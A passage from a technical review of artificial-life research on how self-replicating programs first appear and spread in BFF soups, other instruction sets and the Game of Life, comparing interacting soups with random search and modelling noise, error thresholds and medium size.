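SUBLEQ and RSUBLEQ4 can sustain replicators, which often took over quickly when the experimenters put a hand-written one into the soup. The obstacle is the first appearance. Soups that started random were still almost uniformly random after billions of executions. In BFF, running the programs changes the mix of bytes before any replicator exists. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw nothing in SUBLEQ or RSUBLEQ4 that shifted the distribution of programs, and concluded that replicators in these languages are too rare for random mutation to produce.

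### Where length fails as a predictor

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues believe that the length of the shortest replicator is critical to how likely one is to arise, but they expect other factors to matter too. Their Forth experiments support that expectation. They adapted the instruction set from the Forth soup to the long tape in two ways, and neither produced replicators. A hand-written replicator placed on the same tape spread over all of it and persisted, so the setting did not prevent replication once it had begun. They found no instruction set that worked in both settings without changes.

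Replicators did emerge on the long tape in a different Forth dialect. Eight threads each ran up to 1,000 instructions from a random position, then started again from another, with one random mutation per 400,000 instructions executed. A durable replicator typically emerged after 180 billion instructions, and so after about 450,000 mutations, or seven for every byte on the tape. This took only a minute at three billion instructions a second.

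Cruder replicators, which arose within seconds, were strings of instructions without a loop that put numbers on the stack and copied them. They filled their surroundings with copies until mutations broke them. The durable replicators had loops, usually with a long stretch of useless code before a working part of about seven instructions. The useless code probably helps because execution starts at random places, and starting in the middle of the working part usually causes an error. On the 8080, by contrast, the loopless pair 01 C5 spreads so well that the experimenters never saw a loop emerge.

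The order in which copiers appear on the Z80 is also hard to explain by length. Stack copiers come before LDIR copiers, even though they need the whole tape and LDIR copiers need only four bytes. Cicala and colleagues do not explain this, but a likely reason is that a stack copier can be built up in pieces. A load and a push, which take two particular bytes three places apart, are already enough to write two bytes into the neighbour. LDIR does nothing useful until DE points to the right place.

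Cicala and colleagues also ran a control that changed only the instruction set. They disabled LDIR and two related instructions, leaving only LDD, which copies one byte at a time. A compact replicator now needed its own loop, and the version they tested was 11 bytes long. These replicators displaced the stack copiers, but much more slowly than LDIR copiers had. This is good evidence that a missing instruction delays the replicators that depend on it. But the control tested how one replicator replaces another, so we can infer little from it about how long the first one takes to appear.

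In some settings, 11 bytes is short enough for a replicator to arise by chance. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) used a modified Z80 on which both programs in a pair run at once and every instruction uses energy. The best replicator they describe writing for it has 11 bytes. Replicators still emerged from random bytes in a population of 16,384 tapes, an eighth the size of the usual BFF soup.

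Lengths in different languages are also hard to compare because their symbols carry different amounts of information. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) includes a toy machine language with five symbols, in which the four-symbol sequence STFM replicates. A random four-symbol sequence has a 1 in 625 chance of being STFM. Four random bytes, each with 256 possible values, are nearly seven million times less likely to match a given sequence. Measured in bits, the toy replicator is about 9 bits long, the seven instructions of an Amoeba colony member are 35, and the RSUBLEQ4 replicator is 200.

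All of these are upper limits on the information content a replicator needs, because each comes from counting every symbol of one known program. In Avida, the same kind of count gave a figure almost three times too high. A later version of Amoeba also produced replicators more readily than expected. Its designers changed how programs find addresses and injected random material during the run, and *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* reports that people had expected such changes to make a replicator highly unlikely. Replicators appeared after some instructions had become more common than others and short useful fragments had spread through memory.

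The same caution applies to SUBLEQ. If the experimenters' billions of executions tested, say, ten billion different random programs, finding no replicator suggests a density below roughly one in ten billion, or an information content above about 33 bits. The true figure could be as high as the 200 bits of the hand-written RSUBLEQ4 program, but it could also be 40 bits, in which case a search a few hundred times larger could find a replicator.

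## Do interacting programs find replicators faster than random sampling does?

The bound on SUBLEQ treats each program that a soup runs as one random draw. In 2024, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought that a BFF soup did better than random draws. They credited its replicators to self-modification, in which programs rewrite themselves and one another, rather than to luck in the starting bytes or the noise. In July 2026, Knierim and colleagues, including two of the 2024 researchers, compared a running soup with plain random search and concluded that interaction between BFF programs is "not an unusually powerful search operator".

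### The 2024 argument

A replicator in a soup can come from the random bytes that fill it at the start, from noise, or from what the programs write. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether the starting bytes were the usual source by looking at how soon replicators took over. A replicator copies itself when it is the left-hand tape of a pair, which happens about half the time, so its numbers can grow by about half in each epoch. At that rate, a single replicator needs about 29 epochs to fill a soup of 131,072 tapes. Replicators took over only three of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 epochs, against about 400 of 1,000 that ran for up to 16,000 epochs. If soups often contained a replicator at the start, many more of the short runs should have been taken over, so most of the successful replicators must have arisen during the run.

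Replicators also arise in soups without noise, so noise is not essential. Knierim and colleagues found that before a takeover, an interaction changes between one byte in 200 and one byte in 50, depending on the dialect of BFF and how long the soup has been running. The default noise in the 2024 experiments changes one byte in about 4,200 per epoch. The programs' own writing therefore changes at least 20 times as many bytes as noise does, so the 2024 team was probably right about where its replicators came from.

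But this does not show that the programs' writing is better at finding replicators than random changes would be, because the longer runs test far more programs. A soup of 131,072 tapes tests about 17 million programs in 128 epochs and 2.1 billion in 16,000. With 125 times as many chances, even random changes should succeed more often in the longer run. The two takeover figures are also roughly what a constant chance of takeover per epoch would produce, so they give no sign that a soup gets better at finding replicators as it runs.

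*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026), which compares BFF with the self-reproducing structures that Nils Barricelli found in his early computer experiments, describes the 2024 result as replicators emerging "through interaction alone". That is accurate, because a soup without noise can produce them, but such a soup could still be slower than random sampling.

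### Catching a replicator before it spreads

To compare a soup with random search, Knierim and colleagues had to detect a replicator when only one copy of it existed. Their detector does this by following nine lines of copies for five generations each.

The number of generations has to be odd because some programs reverse themselves at each copy. In the fifth run, the left-hand tape holds the fourth copy of such a program, which is the right way round again, so the detector can compare it with the original. The right-hand tape holds the fifth copy, which is backwards, so the detector compares the nine right-hand tapes only with each other.

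The detector requires bytes to match at the same positions, which excludes most programs that copy themselves to the wrong place on the neighbouring tape. Knierim and colleagues describe an exception that fills its tape with two alternating byte values, 128 and 130, and has a four-byte copying program near the start. Each copy is shifted two places along, but the shift leaves the alternating pattern unchanged, so 56 of the 64 bytes still match and the program passes. After enough generations, though, the copying program wraps around the end of the tape and breaks.

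A program also has to copy itself fairly reliably to pass the test. If it makes a perfect copy four times out of five and otherwise fails completely, it has a 0.8^5, or about 33%, chance of succeeding in all five generations of a line, and about a 61% chance of doing so in at least three of nine lines. A program that succeeds half the time gets through five generations only 3% of the time, and would pass the test about once in 500 attempts. The first appearances that Knierim and colleagues counted are therefore those of fairly reliable replicators, and cruder copiers may have existed earlier in the same soups.

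### Soups against random tapes

Knierim and colleagues first ran each of 100 soups until the detector found a replicator. This took 2.5 million interactions on average, or 5 million programs, since each interaction uses two.

They then replaced the interactions with a process that only makes new random tapes. With uniform bytes, this search needs 29 million programs per replicator, about six times as many as the soup. On this comparison alone, the soup looks like the better search method.

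Uniformly random tapes are a poor source of replicators, however, because they contain 2.5 instructions on average, fewer than the shortest copying loop needs. The bytes in a running soup do not stay uniformly distributed. Knierim and colleagues recorded which bytes the programs wrote shortly before a takeover, counting only the last change to each byte in an interaction, and then drew random tapes using those frequencies. They found one replicator per 1.7 million programs, about a third as many programs as the soup had needed.

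A person can find useful byte frequencies without the soup by following a very simple rule, in which a fair coin decides whether each byte will be an instruction. With no further tuning, random sampling under this rule took 450,000 programs per replicator, 11 times fewer than the soup. Favouring the value 64 as well reduced the number to 94,000.

The paper describes this last method as roughly 25 times more efficient than the soup, but dividing 5 million programs by 94,000 gives 53. The figure of 25 matches the soup's 2.5 million interactions divided by 94,000 programs, which mixes two units. The paper's other ratios, of about 6, 3 and 10, all compare programs with programs, so 53 is the consistent figure and the error understates the paper's case.

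The differences are too large to be sampling error. If replicators appear in the soups at a constant rate, the average of 100 waiting times has a standard error of about 10%. The figure for uniform bytes is the least certain of the others, with an error of about 17%, because a billion random tapes contain only about 34 replicators at that density.

Knierim and colleagues thank Vassilis Papadopoulos for pointing out how quickly random search finds replicators. The 2024 team could also have tried random tapes, but without a detector it would have had no easy way to recognise a replicator among them. A collection of tapes that never interact cannot fill up with copies, so its compressed size would never have dropped.

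### The same comparison at an equal rate of change

A new random tape replaces all 64 bytes, whereas an interaction in the dialect that Knierim and colleagues used changes between 1% and 2% of them, or about one byte per tape. One could object that random sampling is faster because it makes far more changes for each program it tests.

Knierim and colleagues raised this objection and tested it with a random walk. They started with a random soup, gave every byte a small chance of being replaced, tested all the programs, and repeated. The table compares their results for a one-in-100 chance, which is at the lower end of what they saw in the soup, with those for completely new tapes.

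| Source of the random bytes | Programs tested per replicator, new tapes | Programs tested per replicator, 1 byte in 100 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| Frequencies written by the soup | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| Half instructions or the value 64 | 94,000 | 990,000 |
| Running soup, for comparison | 5 million | 5 million |

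The walk is slower in every row because a tape that has barely changed is hardly a new trial. If one byte in 100 changes in each round, slightly more than half of the tapes stay the same.

Knierim and colleagues' conclusion that the soup is no better than a simple random process holds if someone chooses the byte frequencies well. A walk using the best frequencies needs about a fifth as many programs as the soup, and one using the coin flip needs slightly fewer than the soup. But a walk using the soup's own frequencies needs almost four times as many programs as the soup, or twice as many if it replaces one byte in 50. With uniform bytes, it needs almost 90 times as many. At an equal rate of change, then, the soup does something useful that its byte frequencies do not explain.

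It is unclear why interacting programs find replicators faster than a random walk does. One obvious possibility is that copying moves neighbouring bytes together, so useful fragments can survive and combine. But when Knierim and colleagues restricted how far copied fragments could combine, replicators first appeared only somewhat later. Another is that programs write to some parts of a tape more than others, and that these happen to be the parts where a copying loop can work, whereas the random walk spreads its changes evenly.

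The fairer comparison depends on what limits the search. If the limit is running and testing programs, drawing new tapes from a good source finds a replicator with by far the least running and testing. If the limit is changing bytes, the soup does better than drawing new tapes from its own frequencies. It rewrites about 3 to 6 million bytes for each first appearance of a replicator, while drawing new tapes means writing about 110 million. A random walk with the best frequencies needs only about 600,000.

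### Who supplies the bias

The best random sources depend on someone's knowledge of the language, namely which ten byte values are instructions and, for the value 64, how a BFF program places its heads. A soup that starts from uniform bytes has no such help, so its advantage over uniform sampling is real. When nobody has tuned anything, the relevant figures are 5 million and 29 million.

The knowledge involved is slight, though, and a designer can build it into the language without noticing. If half of all byte values stood for instructions, uniformly random bytes would do about as well as the coin flip does in ordinary BFF. *Digital Life Behavior in the Amoeba World* describes a version of Amoeba that can assign codons to instructions, as the genetic code assigns three-letter codons to amino acids. An instruction with more codons would turn up more often in random material. The coin flip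 is thus much like a change of instruction set, and its speed is another example of how strongly the wait for a replicator depends on how a language encodes its instructions.

Soups also acquire a bias as they run. In the Amoeba experiments of *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, where programs can overwrite one another as they do in BFF, instruction frequencies drifted first, then short fragments spread, all before any replicator formed. Greenbaum and Pargellis, who ran the experiments, tracked these changes by measuring instruction frequencies, sequence lengths and the mutual information between pairs of instructions. Mutual information rises when certain pairs occur more often than the separate frequencies of their instructions would predict, so it can reveal the spread of fragments even when the frequencies have stopped changing.

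The order of events in Amoeba suggests that the early drift makes replicators more likely, but it doesn't show how much time the drift saves. Measuring that would require comparing random programs drawn from Amoeba's drifted frequencies with programs drawn from equal frequencies. Knierim and colleagues made this comparison for BFF and found that the drifted bytes made replicators about 17 times more common. The second stage, in which fragments spread, seems to matter less in BFF, because independently drawn bytes contain no inherited fragments and still yielded a replicator in fewer programs than the soup did.

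The factor of 17 probably overstates how much the drift helps before the first replicator appears. Knierim and colleagues measured the instruction frequencies shortly before a takeover, when the soup may already have contained a replicator copying its own instructions. If so, the frequencies would partly describe that replicator, and a search based on them would be somewhat like Adami and LaBar's in Avida, which deliberately used instruction frequencies from replicators they had already found.

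The byte frequencies also have little time to drift. If Knierim and colleagues used soups of the usual 131,072 tapes, 5 million programs correspond to only about 38 epochs. With 1% to 2% of bytes changing in each interaction, programs would have rewritten between a third and a half of the soup's bytes by then. The rest would still be the original random bytes, which may be why a soup takes more programs to produce a replicator than a source that has the drifted frequencies from the start.

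Knierim and colleagues compare their biased sources to a primordial soup enriched with the precursors of life. Adami had earlier made the comparison in the other direction, using the success of biased searches in Avida to argue about chemistry. He points out that the proportions of amino acids in meteorites are much closer to those in sediment than the proportions produced by laboratory synthesis are. He does not think the first self-replicator was a protein, and uses the example only to show that chemistry without life can produce a helpful bias.

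Knierim and colleagues no longer think that joining two tapes resembles the way living things combine their genes, a comparison that the 2024 work had made natural. They still believe that recombination is powerful in biology, both in crossover, where chromosomes exchange matching stretches of DNA, and in horizontal gene transfer, where genes pass between organisms that are not parent and offspring. But they do not consider the BFF interaction an effective model of either, and they regard finding a good computational version as an open problem. Their results cover only short tapes of fixed length that interact in pairs, so some other kind of interaction might still beat random search.

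### Why takeover and first appearance give such different waits

The 2026 runs also suggest that the first replicator appears much sooner than the 2024 takeovers implied. At the 2024 takeover rate, the average wait for a takeover is about 31,000 epochs, during which a soup tests about 4 billion programs. In the 2026 runs, the first replicator appeared after an average of 5 million programs, about 800 times fewer. At that rate, a soup of 131,072 tapes would produce about three replicators in 128 epochs, but takeovers occurred in only three of the 1,000 soups of 2024 over the same period.

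Some of this gap exists because a replicator must survive as well as appear before it can take over. If replicators appear at a rate of a per epoch and each has a chance s of taking over, takeovers occur at a rate of a × s per epoch. The spread takes a few dozen epochs and the wait takes thousands, so nearly all of the delay must come from a or s being small.

If first appearances were as frequent in the 2024 soups as in the 2026 ones, a would be about one per 38 epochs, and s would have to be about one in 800, far below the 22% of runs in which the hand-written replicator took over. Replicators that arise by chance may well be more fragile, but they would have to be almost 200 times less likely to take over, and the detector already excludes the least reliable ones.

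The other explanation is that the two teams used different dialects of BFF. The 2024 experiments used bff_noheads, in which a replicator like the palindrome needs its five-symbol loop twice, so ten symbols have to be right. The 2026 experiments mostly used bff_selfmove, in which a single four-symbol loop is enough. Replicators ought therefore to be considerably rarer in bff_noheads.

The 22% survival rate gives a rough idea of how much rarer takeovers were than first appearances. If chance replicators in the 2024 soups survived as often as the hand-written one, a takeover every 31,000 epochs implies a first appearance about every 6,900 epochs, or one per 900 million programs tested. If they survived less often, first appearances were more common. The 2024 team traced one first replicator, which appeared at epoch 2,355, after its soup had tested about 310 million programs. This case doesn't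 settle the rate, because the tracing could have missed earlier replicators that died out.

Knierim and colleagues repeated their experiments in several BFF dialects and report very similar results, but they give waiting times only for bff_selfmove. They may mean that soups compare similarly with random search in every dialect, which could be true even if the waiting times differed greatly. Running the detector on bff_noheads soups until replicators take over would give a and s separately, and show how much of the 800-fold gap comes from the dialect and how much from replicators that failed to spread.

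## How do noise and the size of the medium change the waiting time?

After choosing a language, an experimenter chooses how much noise to add and how many programs the soup will hold. More noise and more programs both give replicators more chances to appear. But noise also breaks existing replicators, so adding more helps only up to a point.

### Noise in the BFF soups

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) ran their soups at several mutation rates. Replicators took over sooner when the rate was higher than the default of 0.024%. With no noise, they took over about as often as at the default rate. Another set of runs had no noise and fixed pairings, so the starting bytes determined everything that followed. Replicators took over in about 50% of these runs, against 40% with the default settings.

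The default noise makes so little difference because the programs' own writing changes at least 20 times as many bytes.

Knierim and colleagues ran soups in which programs could change very little. They cancelled every interaction in which a program copied anything, so a byte could change only when a program added 1 to it or subtracted 1 from it. After 50 million epochs, only 40% of the runs had produced a replicator. When copying is allowed, a soup of the usual size produces a replicator in a few dozen epochs.

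### How many random changes does it take to make a replicator?

Knierim and colleagues' random walk, in which bytes change at random and programs never interact, isolates the effect of noise. The table shows the results for uniformly random bytes and for the best biased source, in which half of the new bytes are instructions or the value 64. The counts of replaced bytes are calculated as the number of programs tested times 64 bytes times the chance of replacement.

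| Chance of replacing a byte | Programs tested per replicator, uniform bytes | Bytes replaced per replicator, uniform bytes | Programs tested per replicator, biased bytes | Bytes replaced per replicator, biased bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 950 million | 300 million | 1.9 million | 610,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 440 million | 280 million | 990,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 million | 260 million | 520,000 | 670,000 |
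| Every byte | 29 million | 1.9 billion | 94,000 | 6 million |

At low rates, doubling the rate cuts the number of programs tested per replicator by about half, so the number of replaced bytes hardly changes. With uniform bytes, a replicator takes roughly 300 million random replacements. The small differences between the first three rows could be chance, because Knierim and colleagues tested 10 billion programs for each entry, which yields only about ten replicators at the lowest rate and 50 at one in 50.

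Replacing every byte takes more than six times as many replacements, apparently because a replicator depends on about seven of its 64 bytes. In a large collection of tapes undergoing random changes, the share of replicators stays at about one in 29 million, so each round must create about as many replicators as it destroys. If a round destroys a replicator with probability d, one program in 29 million/d is a new replicator. At a replacement rate of one in 100, the measured figure was one in 440 million, which gives d = 6.6%, as expected if about seven bytes had to stay the same. The other two rates give between six and eight bytes. This assumes that the experimenters counted each replicator only when it appeared. If they had counted it again in every round it lasted, all the rates would have given about one in 29 million.

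Seven is plausible for this dialect of BFF, where the copying loop takes four bytes and a few others set the positions of the heads. The biased source gives about ten, probably because a replaced filler byte is much more likely to become an instruction with that source, and an extra instruction can break the program.

The default noise contributes little. It replaces about 2,000 bytes per epoch, so 300 million replacements would take roughly 150,000 epochs, compared with about 38 for the running soup.

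That makes the faster takeovers at high noise harder to explain. Even if noise replaced 4% of all bytes in every epoch, well over 100 times the default rate, a soup relying on noise alone would test about 120 million programs per replicator, more than 20 times as many as an interacting soup does. If the 2024 dialect behaves similarly, noise must have helped in some other way. It might have given programs new bytes to copy or brought back instructions that had become rare. The 2024 runs measured only takeovers, so noise might also have improved a replicator's chances of spreading after it appeared.

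### The error threshold

In the random walk, more noise always reduces the number of programs tried per replicator found, because the detector records a replicator as soon as it appears, even if it doesn't last. In a soup, a replicator must last long enough to copy itself. If noise breaks copies faster than replicators make them, the replicators die out. Biologists call the mutation rate above which this happens the error threshold.

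A simple model gives its approximate value in BFF. Let u be the mutation rate and k the number of bytes that must stay the same for the program to replicate. A replicator survives one epoch of noise with probability

Q = (1 − u)^k.

Without noise, the number of replicators grows by a factor of about 1.5 each epoch while they are few among random tapes. With noise, it grows only if 1.5 × Q is greater than 1, which requires u to be below about 0.41/k.

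With ten essential bytes, as in the palindromic replicator, the threshold is about 4% per epoch. If all 64 bytes were essential, it would be about 0.6%. The default rate of 0.024% is about 25 times lower than the lower threshold.

The model also gives the share of the soup that replicators hold once their numbers settle. When one replicator copies itself over another, the number does not rise, so growth slows as replicators become common. If x is their share, an epoch multiplies it by Q(1.5 − x/2), and it stops changing at

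x = 3 − 2/Q.

In the model, replicators with ten essential bytes make up over 99% of the soup at the default noise, about 79% at a mutation rate of 1%, and none of it at 4%. The mutation rate at which replicators die out is probably lower in practice, because the model leaves out damage from other programs, which can destroy a replicator before it first copies itself.

The threshold falls as the number of essential bytes rises, so a replicator with twice as many tolerates only about half as much noise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that a high mutation rate limits how much information programs can carry. Noise strong enough to help a search may therefore keep any replicator it finds from becoming more complex.

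Cicala and colleagues measured how well three kinds of Z80 replicator withstand noise. In each round, they replaced one random byte of a replicator and ran it beside a blank tape. They did this for one, four or eight rounds, with the damage carrying over from one round to the next. A trial succeeded if the last run produced an exact copy. In 100 trials for each case, programs that use the block-copy instruction LDIR succeeded most often, followed by those that copy one byte at a time in a loop, and then by those that copy using the stack.

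The number of essential bytes explains this order. The LDIR replicator depends on four of its 32 bytes, so a random replacement misses them seven times out of eight, and eight replacements all miss them about 34% of the time. The same calculation for the 11-byte loop gives about 3%. A stack copier uses its whole tape, so almost any change spoils the copy.

In the soups, Cicala and colleagues gave each program a one-in-64 chance of having one byte replaced per epoch. Noise at that rate breaks at most about 1.6% of stack copiers and about 0.2% of LDIR copiers per epoch, far too few to stop either from spreading. The threshold matters much more for replicators that have to preserve hundreds or thousands of bytes.

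A replicator could avoid this limit by correcting its own errors. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* distinguishes this from error correction by the medium, which would protect every pattern equally and so would not show that the replicator itself can cope with noise. In a computer, the hardware usually corrects the errors.

### Scaling up the soup

If every program in a soup has the same small chance q of becoming a replicator in an epoch, independently of the others, the chance that none of n programs does is

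(1 − q)^n ≈ exp(−qn).

The hazard rate of first appearance is then qn, which is proportional to the size of the soup. If each new replicator has a fixed chance of taking over, the hazard rate for the first one that does is also proportional to size.

The 2024 soups had a 40% chance of being taken over by a replicator within 16,000 epochs, a hazard of about 3.2 per 100,000 epochs. In a soup 1,000 times larger, with 131 million tapes, the hazard would be 3.2 per 100 epochs. The replicator that goes on to take over would then appear after 31 epochs on average instead of 31,000.

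Takeover would come about 400 times sooner, not 1,000, because the replicator still has to spread after it appears. Spreading through the usual soup takes about 29 epochs, which is negligible beside the 31,000-epoch wait for a replicator. In the larger soup, spreading takes about 46 epochs, longer than the wait of about 31, so the average time to takeover would be about 77 epochs.

Making the soup larger still would shorten the wait very little. A soup a million times the usual size would produce many successful replicators in its first epoch, and each would have to fill only part of it. If any two programs can meet, replicators would fill the soup after about 50 epochs, and this time would be almost the same for all larger soups. On a grid, where replicators reach only their neighbours, the minimum time would be longer, but it would also stop depending on size.

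All of this assumes a constant hazard, and the early epochs matter most in a large soup. The only direct evidence about them is the three takeovers in the 1,000 short runs, which are consistent with an early hazard between a fifth of the later one and nearly three times as high. The times of the 400 or so takeovers in the longer runs are a better test of whether the hazard changes later on. If it is constant, about half of them should have happened before epoch 7,000.

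In the larger soup, the first replicators appear while most tapes still hold their original random bytes, so how quickly they appear depends on how common replicators are in the initial soup. In the dialect of the 2026 experiments, a soup of 29 million uniformly random tapes, about 220 times the usual size, would contain one replicator on average before any program ran, and a soup of 131 million would contain four or five. Once a soup is this large, there is no wait for the first replicator, so it no longer matters how quickly interactions produce one.

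### Is the wait really proportional to size?

Nobody seems to have measured the waiting time in a BFF soup at several sizes while keeping everything else the same. The experiments range from 16,384 tapes to more than 500,000, but they also differ in language, program length and pairing rules.

Proportionality still has a good argument behind it when programs interact only with near neighbours. An effect then spreads a limited distance per epoch, so distant regions cannot influence each other for a long time. Until they do, a large soup is equivalent to many smaller soups running side by side, and its chance of producing a replicator can be calculated from theirs. When any two programs can meet, the soup has no separate regions, but before a takeover the programs change so few bytes that most tapes still have little in common.

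The argument covers first appearances, which happen on a single tape, and is less reliable for anything that depends on a sequence of earlier successes. Cicala and colleagues rewarded programs for evaluating polynomials. They compared a population split into 32 areas, each with its own polynomial and occasional contact with the others, with populations of the same total size that worked on one polynomial at a time. The single-task populations had 32 times as many programs for each polynomial but solved at most 15 of the 32. The divided population did far better because solutions to easy tasks spread to areas with harder ones, and size could not replace these intermediate steps. Simple replicators in BFF don't seem to need such steps, since random sampling finds the replicators directly, but more complex replicators might.

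*Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* considers the extreme case where so many sequences interact that their quantities change smoothly and predictably. The question then becomes what share a replicator can hold against the processes that destroy it, rather than when it first appears. Even a replicator that keeps appearing may not take over. For example, suppose two mirror-image molecules each help to form more of their own kind. If they can also fall apart into their building blocks, the more common kind breaks up at a higher rate, and the mixture ends up with equal amounts of both, even if one had a head start. This argument relies on thermodynamics, which BFF's rules do not have to obey, so it does not predict the outcome of a BFF soup.

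### Claims about very large Game of Life boards

The boldest claims about the size of the medium concern the Game of Life, which John Conway devised and which first appeared in print in 1970. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change in step according to a fixed rule. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three neighbours are live, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. The rule uses no random numbers, so the starting pattern determines everything that follows.

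*Self-replication and Computational Universality* proves that any cellular automaton able to simulate every other one of the same dimension, cell block by cell block, can support self-replicators. Life can do this, so it can contain them. Conway had earlier designed one for Life, which *Fully self-directed replication* lists among the designs that nobody has built. Such designs can be very large. The same page estimates that a replicator Edgar Codd designed for another automaton in 1968, which Tim Hutton later built, would take 1,000 years to copy itself once.

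Conway expected living patterns to emerge and spread on huge random boards with very few live cells. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* makes a more formal conjecture about square boards whose opposite edges join. It proposes that for every such board above some size, there is a fraction δ > 0 such that at least that fraction of starting patterns eventually lead to non-trivial self-replication.

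The conjecture is weaker than it sounds, because its wording lets δ depend on the size of the board. A board of A cells has 2^A possible starting patterns, so if one of them leads to replication, δ can be 2^(−A). The conjecture is therefore true if every large enough board has at least one such pattern. The interesting version would require the same δ for every large enough board. Both versions also need a definition of self-replication that works on a finite board, because the paper's condition requires a pattern to produce arbitrarily many copies, which no finite board can hold.

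If some pattern in Life can copy itself on an empty board, the share of random boards on which copying happens at least once approaches 100% as boards grow. Suppose the copy takes T generations. Effects in Life travel at most one cell per generation, so an empty border T cells wide protects the pattern until the copy is finished. Let W be the number of cells in the pattern, the space for its copy and the border together. If every cell is live or dead with equal chance, a given patch of W cells has the right contents with probability 2^(−W), so a board with far more than 2^W cells will almost certainly contain such a patch at the start. It remains unclear whether the copies would go on copying in the surrounding debris.

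The required boards are enormous. *Conway's game "Life" perturbed* (Vidunas and Vaicekauskas, 2025) describes a board covering the disc of the Milky Way, with cells the size of the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^(−35) metres. That board would have about 2 × 10^111 cells, enough to contain any given 19-by-19 patch somewhere at the start, but probably not a given 20-by-20 patch. A replicator with its empty border would need a far larger patch.

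Counting one exact patch overstates the difficulty, as counting every instruction of a hand-written program did in Avida. Many different starting patterns may develop into the same replicator, and much of the border may not need to be empty. Conway's sparse boards make an empty border more likely, but they make each live cell of the pattern less likely. The combined effect is unknown, so nobody can say how large a random board would have to be.

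Without noise, waiting longer cannot make up for a board that is too small. A finite board has a finite number of states, so it must eventually repeat one and then cycle forever. If no replicator has appeared by then, none ever will. In a soup with noise, a small medium that runs for a long time can test as many programs as a large one that runs briefly.

Vidunas and Vaicekauskas added noise to Life by letting any cell flip at random, so rarely that the board settles between flips. They looked for "immortal" groups of patterns, which would change only into one another under noise and never die out. They found none on boards from 5 by 5 to 10 by 10 cells when they started from a block of four live cells. Every non-empty pattern they reached could eventually decay to an empty board. An empty board returns to empty after each flip, because a single live cell dies in the next generation.

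They also followed nine common small patterns on an infinite board, where the results were more encouraging. In their simplest model, about 64% of the patterns that left this group became larger or more complicated, and 36% vanished. They did not follow the larger patterns further. A board of 100 cells is also too small to test replicators that need thousands of cells.

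## Does a replicator that has appeared spread and evolve?

A program that can copy itself may still vanish within a few epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted a hand-written, self-replicating BFF palindrome in 1,000 random soups and ran each for 128 epochs. Replicators took over 22% of these soups, compared with 0.3% of soups that started without the palindrome, so nearly all of the successes came from the planted program.

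### How a working replicator dies out

Noise can destroy a lone replicator, and so can the code to its left in a pair, but neither seems to happen often enough to explain so many losses. At the default rate, noise hits one of the palindrome's ten essential bytes only about once in 400 epochs, and a random tape has so few instructions that it seldom writes to its neighbour.

Judging from the palindrome's instructions, a likelier cause is that it usually destroys itself. The computer runs the two tapes as one program, so if the palindrome is the right-hand tape and nothing in the left-hand tape stops the run, execution continues into the palindrome. Both heads are then still at or near the first byte of the left-hand tape. The palindrome's loop starts copying from there, and the write head's first step left wraps round to the last byte of the joined tapes, which belongs to the palindrome. The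 loop therefore copies the left-hand tape in reverse over the palindrome, and on about the 59th pass it overwrites the bracket that closes the loop.

A closing bracket in the left-hand tape normally keeps execution from reaching the right-hand tape. The program ends at the bracket if no opening bracket precedes it, and otherwise usually loops until its time runs out. Each random byte has a 1/256 chance of being a closing bracket, so about 22% of random 64-byte tapes contain at least one (1 − (255/256)^64).

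That share also gives the palindrome's chance of founding a lasting line. Let s be the chance that it survives an interaction as the right-hand tape, and q the chance that all its descendants eventually die out. Half the time it is on the left and becomes two replicators, whose lines both die out with probability q². Otherwise it is on the right, where it either survives, with probability s, or is lost. So

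q = ½q² + ½sq + ½(1 − s),

which has the solutions q = 1 and q = 1 − s. When the average number of copies grows, the smaller solution is the right one, and the line survives with probability s. With s at 22%, the model predicts the takeover rate that the experiment found.

The agreement is closer than one would expect from such a rough model. The model ignores noise and any other damage, and with 1,000 runs, sampling error alone is about 1.3 percentage points. Recording what overwrote the lost replicators would test the explanation directly.

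If it is right, the palindrome also spreads more slowly than its copying suggests. Only a replicator unharmed on the right could reach the maximum growth of half per epoch, which would fill the usual soup in 29 epochs. The palindrome grows by s/2, or 11%, per epoch on average, so it would need roughly 100 epochs. While rare, it could also withstand less noise, about 1% per byte per epoch instead of 4%.

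Copying errors can also wipe out a replicator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recount that Rasmussen's team put into Coreworld a working replicator more complex than the pair of instructions that often took over there. It failed to take over, and mutations caused by its own copying eventually drove it extinct.

### Blocking the spread without blocking the appearance

Knierim and colleagues showed that a soup can keep producing replicators even if none of them can spread. They were testing a claim that replicators emerge only if programs can build up copied fragments step by step.

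They define a merger as a copy of two or more consecutive bytes that no program had copied together before. If one program copies the bytes A and B together, and a later program copies AB together with C, the second merger builds on the first. Over the history of a soup, such steps form a family tree of fragments. The depth of a merger is the number of rounds of merging behind it, and its width is the number of different parents the new string has. The experimenters limited either depth or width and cancelled any interaction that exceeded the limit, leaving both tapes unchanged.

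Even with a limit of 2, the first replicator appeared only somewhat later than usual, but replicators did not take over the soup, probably because replication counts as a merger. A new replicator's bytes come from many places, so the first time it copies them all together, the merger far exceeds the limit and the computer undoes the copy. The detector still recognises these programs as replicators because it tests them beside random noise, apparently without the limit.

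With only the older compression test, the experimenters would have concluded that the limits prevented replicators from arising.

### How fast a replicator spreads

The layout of the medium determines how long a replicator takes to spread. In a well-mixed soup of n programs, where any two can meet, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that a replicator typically takes over at least half the soup in about log n epochs. They also ran BFF on a grid of 240 by 135 tapes, where each tape could interact only with tapes at most two places away in each direction. There the time was proportional to the grid's side length, which is √n for a square grid.

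Paley, Taraskin and Elliott (2007), in *Temporal and dimensional effects in evolutionary graph theory*, derived similar rules for any favoured type spreading through a population. In a mixed population, every member of the new type can replace a member of the old one, so its numbers grow in proportion to themselves. On a lattice, members inside a patch are surrounded by their own kind, and only those at the edge gain ground. In D dimensions, a patch of m members has an edge of about m^((D−1)/D) members. Its growth is therefore

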